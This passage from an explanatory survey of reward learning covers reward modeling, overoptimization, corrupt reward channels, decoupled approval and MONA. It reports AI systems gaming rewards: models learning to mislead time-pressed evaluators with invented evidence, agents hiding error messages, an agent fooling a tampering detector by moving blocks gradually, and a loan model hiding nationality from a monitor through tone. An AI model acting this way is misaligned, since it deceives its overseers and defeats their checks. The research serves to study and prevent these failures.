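They also give a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants. Every few steps, the reward function gives the agent a reward if its history so far belongs to H, and nothing otherwise. If H isn't empty, an agent that maximizes this reward will stay within H.

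The argument doesn't explain how to find this function. Leike and colleagues list further requirements: the network must be able to represent the function, people must be able to supply enough data, the network must generalize correctly from that data, and the agent's behavior must end up close enough to H. An agent that chooses among four actions 100 times has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible action sequences. People can judge a few thousand of them, so the network must generalize to nearly all the rest.

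The argument has two further gaps. First, bad luck may spoil even the best plan, so when H is nonempty, the reward may only make good behavior as likely as possible, not certain. Second, the argument assumes that the reward function will keep supplying the reward. H contains no histories with tampering, so the function gives no reward for them, but an agent that replaces the function gets its reward from the replacement. The argument therefore shows that an intended reward function exists, but not that the implemented one will match it or stay in place.

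### Agents that help people judge other agents

Some results are too technical or too long for a person to judge, or take too long to appear. Recursive reward modeling trains agents to help people judge them. Users train a first agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modeling. A₁ then helps them judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. The helper might summarize data, solve part of the problem or examine the internal workings of the agent being judged.

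Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Without help, a user would have to read an entire novel to give one piece of feedback. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so users could train the assistants with reward modeling.

The assistants must cover every aspect that matters. If none of them checks for originality, for example, the author agent can copy the plot of an existing book without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose how to divide up the evaluation and another to look for aspects the proposal leaves out.

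Leike et al. (2018) describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) as a way to train agents to answer questions. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current agent answer those, and the person combines the answers. The agent then learns to give the combined answer directly. It can now answer somewhat harder questions alone, so the person and copies of the improved agent can answer still harder ones together. In recursive reward modeling, people and their assistants judge the agent's results instead of producing answers for it to imitate.

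Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems. In one, the agent had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same reshuffling. This question can be divided into smaller ones, because sixteen applications amount to eight followed by another eight. The agent learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program divided the questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can divide real tasks.

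An open question is whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next. Suppose each round of training adds an error of 1 percentage point and also passes on *c* times the previous agent's error:

*error of Aₖ = 1 + c × error of Aₖ₋₁.*

With *c* = 2, the errors are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 points, so the sixth agent is useless. With *c* = ½, the error stays below 2 points for any number of agents. Leike and colleagues hope to dampen errors by using groups of agents or training agents to look for mistakes. If that works and reward modeling is reliable at each step, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is reliable. Nobody has measured *c* for a real chain of agents, and a single number may not describe it, since an assistant's errors matter most where the next agent learns to exploit them.

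### The analogy with complexity classes

Leike and colleagues support the assumption about judging with an analogy from the theory of computation, taken from earlier work on training AI systems to debate each other. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once may take very long, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

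In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior *x* and the user checks whether it is good. This corresponds to the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an *x* that passes the check φ", which is the form of an NP problem. With one assistant, the formula becomes

*∃x ∀y φ(x, y).*

Suppose *x* is a program that should never crash. A user can't try every input *y*, but an assistant can search for one that causes a crash, and the user only has to run the program on that input. Each further assistant adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with finitely many such alternations, which suggests that the recursive method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

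Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are much easier to check than to find, but no one has proved it.

The analogy would be limited even if P and NP were proven to differ. Such a proof would cover only the hardest cases of formal problems. The check φ in the formula also never makes a mistake, but a user can misjudge a novel, and an assistant can miss the one input that crashes a program. Whether people can judge the work of capable agents is an empirical question.

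### Protecting an inaccurate reward model

Leike and colleagues suggest securing the software, hardware and feedback against tampering, and also designing agents that plan with the current reward model. Natural-language instructions could arrive through a separate channel, which would be easier to protect than anything the agent observes in its environment.

None of this makes the reward model more accurate. If a reward model in the rocks-and-diamonds grid has wrongly learned to favor rocks, an agent that plans with it will gather rocks no matter how well designers protect the model. To correct the model, people have to keep giving feedback, and the agent's behavior affects what they see and judge.

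Designers could block that path by finishing the reward model first and then freezing it. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The model's predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the model overrated.

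When training continued with fresh feedback, annotators marked down the bad clips as they appeared, so such exploits were temporary. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. But Atari is a favorable case for continued feedback, because an agent that can act only inside a game can reach its annotators only through the clips, and mistakes are often visible within two seconds. Designers of an agent that talks to its evaluators have to choose between freezing the reward model, which lets the agent exploit its errors, and continuing to update it, which lets the agent influence it.

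In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, feedback from real people led to clearly worse play than the program's feedback. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward the movements in those clips for their own sake, and the agent got stuck repeating them.

### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this kind of exploitation sets in for language models. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers against a small model and recorded how the gold model scored those answers.

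In one method, best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the resulting distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score followed the formula

*R(d) = d (α − β d),*

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises until d = α / 2β and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the gold score there is 1. Choosing the best of about 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a gold score of only 0.75, although the small model rates the chosen answers more highly.

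For reinforcement learning, the formula is *d* (α − β log *d*), with different constants. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which designers often add to prevent over-optimization, worked no better than stopping training early.

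Random error explains part of the shortfall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus noise that varies just as much, an answer that scores 4 points above average will be only 2 points better on average. Such noise would slow the improvement but never reverse it. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have been of a different kind or that something besides noise contributed to the fall.

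More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement from *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K*:

*gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).*

Here σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and optimizing harder has no effect on it. The effect of comparisons grows roughly as √log M, so going from 600 to 300,000 raises this term by about 40%. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

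The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing some answers gives no information about any others. Real reward models do generalize, but the formula still fitted their results well. Aouad and colleagues trained models of three sizes on up to 300,000 comparisons, and √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold scores came from another reward model, not from people. This one had 70 billion parameters.

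### Accurate on the training data, wrong where it counts

A reward model can do well in tests and still lead to terrible behavior. Suppose 1 training example in 1,000 shows an exploit whose true reward is −1, but the model scores it at 2. The model scores everything else correctly, and the best legitimate behavior is worth 1. Its mean squared error on the training data is 3² / 1,000 = 0.009. An agent trained on this model will choose the exploit every time, because the model scores it higher than any legitimate behavior. The model's mean squared error on the agent's behavior is then 3² = 9, a thousand times higher than on the training data.

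*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage by combining the training error with an amplification factor, which grows as the agent's behavior moves away from the training data. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for reward modeling with language models. The bound holds only if everything the agent does had some chance of appearing in the training data, so it does not limit the error on an exploit that could never have appeared there.

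A reward model that fits people's judgments perfectly may still be inadequate if those judgments measure something other than reward. Suppose a robot can wait at no cost, pay 1 to order a parcel, or collect a parcel worth 10. People who compare snapshots may prefer paying to waiting, because a parcel will follow. A reward model trained on these choices rewards the payment itself, and an agent may keep paying without collecting a parcel. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this can happen. In its example, the learned reward of each state equals the state's true long-term value plus a constant. The policy that maximizes the learned reward earns a true reward of −1 per step, while the best policy earns a positive average.

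A reward model needs more than accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly the same reward to everything the agent currently does. A less accurate model may produce faster improvement if it separates good answers from bad ones more widely.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most pessimistic case. It studies a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward function that depends on outcomes, whether people wrote the function or a network learned it. Under its conditions, the agent does worse than an untrained one unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A superintelligent robot with a slightly wrong goal may rearrange the world to meet it, which is worse than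 falling over harmlessly as an untrained robot would. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

Readers have little reason to accept the conclusion if they doubt one of those conditions, that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill would be far worse than doing nothing useful. The proof also covers only fixed reward functions, so it doesn't rule out people correcting the model as training proceeds. But the amount of information people can provide is a serious constraint in either case. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour from each person. At 300 bits per hour, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to provide a million bits.

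### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

The experiments with gold models and game scores all had a reliable source of feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran tests with human evaluators. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and a student with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

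Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for answers to questions and by 14.3 points for programs, but the share that was correct hardly changed. Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. With one reward model, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, on questions that the language model got wrong both times. For programs, this acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points.

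The trained model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. This is evidence against the hope that asking for an explanation makes yes-or-no questions easy to judge, at least for evaluators in a hurry. Wen and colleagues used small models from 2023 and strict time limits, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact rates. But nobody set out to train the models to deceive, and a detector that almost always caught deliberately planted deception did no better than chance here.

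Under the definitions used so far, this is gaming, because the models exploited a frozen reward and the evaluators' judgments did not feed back into training. If those judgments had been used for training, the misleading arguments would also have corrupted the next reward model, and the same behavior would have counted as feedback tampering.

Evaluators may also lack the evidence they need. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose not trying is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −3, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −4. An evaluator who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and so values the result at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. The evaluator therefore rates hiding the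 error above showing it, although hiding it is worse. To rate hiding lower, the evaluator would have to think a hidden failure was more than 75% likely.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent spends effort making its good work visible, for example by printing long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that when standard reward modeling with partial evidence selects the wrong policy, that policy shows at least one of the two faults. The proof assumes that each state always looks the same to the evaluator, and that the best policy doesn't also look best.

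A human model that includes what evaluators can see helps, but not always. If a successful installation produces the same log with or without suppressed errors, and the evaluator considers the two equally likely, feedback reveals only the average value of the two outcomes. An average of 5 could mean that both are worth 5, or that suppressing errors is worth 10 and leaving them visible is worth 0. Even unlimited comparisons would not distinguish the two possibilities. In four small tests, a learner with the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy three times, and standard reward modeling never did. When no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in what the agent learns.

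### Whether assistance improves people's judgment

The recursive method depends on assistants that make people better judges. Experiments in 2025 gave mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI system that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

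The AI system was less reliable when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI system's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

The kind of help made a large difference. When the assistant also displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much and accepted its errors. Once practice had made people better at the task, search results no longer improved their accuracy, and the forms of assistance that pushed them toward a verdict reduced it. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the assistance. The study took its correct answers from careful human raters, so it covers only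 judgments that people can make with enough effort.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which help from a model gave human judges no overall advantage. In earlier work, a person consulting a model could do better than either the person or the model alone. The new studies used questions on which participants were unlikely to have any knowledge that the model lacked. People who have little to add may accept the model's answer, and in a chain of assistants this would pass the model's errors on to the next agent.

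Leike and colleagues' second example of a hard task is writing a research paper, with another agent trained to review it. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains a similar reviewer, a small language model, on reviews from a machine-learning conference, and rewards it for points that are sound, substantial and cover what matters. This training also raised the model's F1 score on other kinds of review, from 7.2% to 10.5% on computer code and from 13.8% to 20.1% on legal contracts. An F1 score is high only if a reviewer finds most of the problems and raises few false ones. On stories, the trained model found 90% of the expected points, up from 78%, but this measure doesn't count false ones. A small reviewer trained in one field is thus still a poor judge in others, though some of its skill carries over.

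Critiques can also make reward models easier to check. Some newer reward models write one before choosing between two answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates such models by matching their critiques against the reasons people gave. If a person gave five reasons, the model gave seven, and three matched, the score is 2 × 3 / (5 + 7) = 0.5. A low score can reveal that a model picks the right answer for the wrong reasons and may fail when those reasons no longer favor the right answer.

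### Rewards that a program can check

Christiano and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task: those an algorithm can score, such as games; those people can score, such as driving well; and those people can't judge, such as designing a transit system. For the first kind, designers don't need a reward model, and the agent has no human feedback to influence.

Learned rewards are still common. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues wrote that the final training of language models typically involves learning a reward model of users' preferences. Sometimes the reward model is only implicit, because training adjusts the language model directly to fit the preference comparisons. Lang and colleagues show that this direct method has the same problems with partial evidence.

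A reward can be wrong even when it comes from tests rather than a learned model. In a programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people usually try only a few simple cases. A complete check took 34 tests on average. The model learned to write programs that passed the easy tests and failed others. Using more tests would have prevented some of these failures, but someone has to think of the tests, and an agent that can edit them may do that instead of fixing its program.

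## Feedback on actions the agent does not take

An agent that edits its own tests is scored on the edited tests. Reward modeling has a similar weakness, because people judge what the agent has just done, and by then it may already have misled them or corrupted the feedback they send. Decoupled feedback is about an action or situation other than the one the agent is currently bringing about. If the agent interferes with its feedback, the corrupted answer will therefore usually be about something other than that interference.

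### Corrupt rewards and an impossibility result

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended the Markov decision process to allow for wrong rewards from any cause, including bugs, faulty sensors and tampering. In their corrupt reward decision process, every state *s* has an intended reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function Cₛ. The agent observes

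*R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s)).*

For example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, Cₛ turns every reward into 1, while in states where the sensor works, it leaves the reward unchanged. An agent's regret is the intended reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

Without any limit on what R and C might be, no agent can do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

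1. In the mirror image, the intended reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function turns *x* into Cₛ(1 − x). The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way.
2. At each step, the agent's intended rewards in the two environments add up to 1. If it collects G over *t* steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.
3. Let M be the highest total that any policy could collect in the original and *m* the lowest. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − m.
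4. The agent's regrets in the two environments are M − G and (t − m) − (t − G), which add up to M − m. At least one of them is therefore half of M − m or more.

If the best policy collects a reward of 90 over 100 steps and the worst collects 10, the two regrets add up to 80, so the agent has a regret of at least 40 in one of the two environments. Avoiding the shower is therefore no safer for the robot than standing in it, because the reward it observes for baking cakes might be the corrupt one, and the shower might really be as good as it seems.

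Knowing that corruption is rare helps surprisingly little. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the intended ones, much as a CIRL robot does. They construct environments with *n* risky states, at most two of them corrupt, where this agent can lose 1 − 1/n of reward per step in the long run. With 100 risky states, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1, which is as bad as simply maximizing observed reward. The agent settles on whichever state seems best given its evidence, and nothing it has observed rules out that this state is corrupt.

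A quantilizing agent gets some protection from corrupt rewards by picking at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state. The agent still can't identify which states are corrupt.

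### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the state corrupts the agent's feedback, the agent has no report from another state to check it against. In the decoupled version, an agent in state *s* receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from *s*.

Suppose there are two states, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them corrupts its feedback. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The observations might be correct, but both states might also be worth 0, or both might be worth 1. A decoupled agent receives feedback about both states while in each one. If the feedback in both states is that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, it must be correct, because it could only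 be wrong if both states were corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for environments where at most *q* states are corrupt and the agent can always get from one state to another. The agent can learn every intended reward if, for each state, it can get feedback about that state either in a state known to be uncorrupted or in more than 2*q* different states. The robot could, for instance, learn the reward for standing in the shower by asking someone in the kitchen. With *q* = 3, seven reports are enough, because at most three can be wrong and the correct reports, of which there are at least four, agree and form a majority.

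Some ways of learning from people meet these conditions more easily than others. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. A supervisor can carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the lab, where its sensors work. In CIRL, by contrast, a person's action mostly reveals the value of states the person can soon reach, so the agent may be able to learn about a given state from too few others. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a CIRL robot misperceives what a person does in one state and concludes that the person wants to be there. No evidence from the other state contradicts this, so the robot stays.

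These results suit faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is and not on which state the feedback describes. Asking from many places doesn't help if people misjudge a state in the same way wherever the agent asks them.

### Asking about hypothetical behavior

An agent can also ask about situations it has never been in. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It has three stages:

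1. The system trains a model of the environment on recorded behavior, which can come from random exploration or from careful human demonstrations. The model predicts what each action would lead to.
2. It uses this model to invent trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and together they form the reward model. The system then invents new trajectories and repeats the process.
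3. When the reward model has converged and the person is satisfied with it, the agent starts acting in the real environment. It plans with the learned environment model and the learned rewards.

The system looks for four kinds of trajectory. Some are those on which the networks disagree most, since the answers are likely to change the reward model. Others have the highest predicted reward, which exposes behavior that the model overrates, or the lowest, which checks whether it recognizes danger. The rest differ as much as possible from anything the person has labeled. In each case, the system chooses the trajectory τ that maximizes

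*J(τ) + λ log p(τ),*

where J measures how well the trajectory serves its purpose and p(τ) is its probability under the environment model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while a small one allows stranger and possibly more informative cases.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that knew the correct labels. In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. The reward model at first predicted high rewards far beyond the goal, because the initial demonstrations showed that moving in that direction was good. ReQueST had the user label those places, and the neutral labels corrected the error before any agent could exploit it. The final reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Standard reward modeling, in which the user labeled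 only real behavior in the training environment, identified no unsafe states, and its agents failed 75% of the time.

The setup of that comparison strongly favored ReQueST. The researchers had written the rules of movement into its environment model and let it request feedback on any position, while the other agents rarely got near the trap in training. When the test started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Its success in a car-racing game, where training and testing had the same starting conditions, is more convincing. ReQueST outperformed standard reward modeling there, mostly because it requested feedback on a wider range of situations, including driving off the road.

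While the person labels invented trajectories, no agent is acting in the world to influence the answers. But the person judges only what the environment model shows. If the model has never learned that an action corrupts the agent's feedback, no invented trajectory will reveal it. If the model has learned this and a trajectory shows the corruption, the person still has to notice it.

### A test with human raters

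In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people and realistic images. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the system learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve that rated each moment from −1 to 1. Learning how the environment worked therefore took sixteen times as many hours of human work as learning the reward.

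In the version with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to fall off to learn that falling is bad. Contractors caused most of the remaining falls by mistake while exploring. Leaving the recordings of those falls out of the training data did not significantly affect the final agent's safety. The agent ate two of the three apples on average.

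The contractors' judgments alone were an incomplete reward function. They gave higher scores for being closer to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

### Decoupled approval

ReQueST keeps the agent out of the real environment until the reward model is ready. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for an agent that is already acting and can tamper with its feedback. A supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences. Because the score already covers those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest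 approval at each step, without adding up later rewards.

Ideally, the agent would propose each action and wait for a score before carrying it out. Even if it then tampered, the score for tampering would already have arrived uncorrupted. But this would require a supervisor to be available at every step. Decoupled approval aims for the same effect without the wait:

1. In state *s*, the agent draws an action *a* from its policy and carries it out.
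2. It independently draws a second action *k* from the same policy and asks the supervisor about that one.
3. The supervisor gives the approval δ(s, k), but the agent may observe a corrupted number.
4. The agent uses this number to make *k* more or less likely in future. It doesn't use it to evaluate *a*.

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. If the agent takes action *a* in state s, reaches s′ and asks about action k, it observes δ(s, k) + c(s′). Under this assumption, corruption has no effect on the average update (their Proposition 7).

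The proof concerns policy gradients, a family of learning algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters directly. Let ∇ log π(k | s) be the direction in which to change the parameters to make *k* more likely. The algorithm moves them in this direction by an amount proportional to the observed feedback, so the average update is proportional to

*E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)].*

1. This splits into E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)], which is the update without corruption, and E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)], which is the effect of corruption.
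2. The corruption c(s′) depends on *a*, while ∇ log π(k | s) depends on *k*. Because the agent drew *a* and *k* independently, the second term equals E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].
3. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) over all actions is Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum never changes and its gradient is 0.
4. The second term is therefore 0, and only the update without corruption is left.

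If the agent asked about the action it took, *k* would equal *a* and step 2 would fail.

Suppose that working deserves an approval of 1. Tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback the supervisor gives. The agent chooses each with probability ½. Let the policy have one parameter, the log-odds of working, so that ∇ log π is +½ for working and −½ for tampering. The four combinations are equally likely:

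| Action taken | Action asked about | Observed feedback | Change in the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5 |

An ordinary agent always gets feedback on the action it took, so only the first and last rows apply to it. It receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and its average update is (0.5 − 5) / 2 = −2.25, which moves it toward tampering. A decoupled agent receives an average of (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 for working and (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 for tampering. Its average update is (0.5 + 0 + 5.5 − 5) / 4 = +0.25, the same as it would be if tampering were impossible.

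The result holds only on average. A single update in this example can be 22 times as large as the average and may point the wrong way, so the agent needs many samples. The agent also learns to avoid tampering only through the supervisor's approval, so it has no reason to avoid tampering if the supervisor rates it the same as working.

### Experiments in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a platform for 3D simulations in which agents can physically interfere with their feedback. The distance between two blocks encodes each feedback value, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the number it receives. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

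Rahtz and colleagues used similar blocks in a second version of their arena, but told their contractors to draw negative rewards near the blocks. Uesato and colleagues' simulated supervisor ignored tampering. Its approval came from a network they had trained with rewards the agent could not corrupt. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

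| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
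| Rewards sent through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Imitation of a demonstrator, secure channel | 8% | 14.0 |

With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to 6%. An agent with a secure channel, which could gain nothing from tampering, had the same rate. Q-learning needs an extra correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without that correction, the decoupled agent tampered in 19% of episodes.

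Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval, before any decoupling. With policy gradients, approval of the action taken reduced tampering from 78% to 18% and raised the score from 1.0 to 13.4. These agents collected apples normally and tampered only when they came across a block on the way. They didn't look for blocks, because approval gave them no credit for creating a later opportunity to tamper. Decoupling raised the policy-gradient score by only another 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs. The approval agents also had an unusually well-informed supervisor, whose network had already learned the task.

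The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had been trained without it. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest using detectors to decide whether to release a system, or combining them with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

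### When decoupled approval fails

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real situations. An action might raise only the feedback about itself. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 when the agent asks about tampering and nothing when it asks about working. The decoupled agent then sees an average of 1 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

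This depends on how often the agent already tampers. If it tampered less than 10% of the time, questions about tampering would bring less than 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, and the agent would learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may often succeed for this reason when their assumption fails, as it does in REALab, but they haven't proved it.

Other kinds of corruption slow learning down or stop it. If tampering replaces the feedback with 10 instead of adding 10, the agent sees 5.5 for working and 5 for tampering. The ranking is right, but the difference is half as large. If the replacement is permanent, all later feedback is 10, and the agent can learn nothing more.

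Supervisors also have to judge an action without seeing what it leads to. This is harder than judging a result, and almost impossible for an action as small as a single motor command. People can more easily evaluate larger actions, such as going to a certain place, but a larger action gives the agent more opportunities to tamper while carrying it out.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

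Even without decoupling, the approval agents in REALab did not seek out chances to tamper. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) builds on this short-sightedness. Its training method ignores later rewards, so an agent can learn long plans only through an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects each action to be later.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone. It works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the plan, as long as the overseer sees no particular merit in the action that prepares for it.

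The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and a program that returned a constant. With MONA, it earned a lower observed reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Both versions received the same rewards at each step, but MONA gave the tests no credit for making the program easier to write.

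In the second, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

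The model given ordinary training exceeded that limit and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, presenting an applicant's finances favorably if she was Welsh and unfavorably if she was English, although the figures were the same. When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, its accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the switch did not affect it.

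The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. When they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, the model still used tone.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 5 steps, it earns 0.95, while a 15-step route that blocks the camera earns 1.85. In runs with neural networks, agents given ordinary training ended up blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 91.5% of episodes. Agents trained with MONA did this in 0% of episodes and did the intended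 task in 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

### What short-sightedness costs and leaves open

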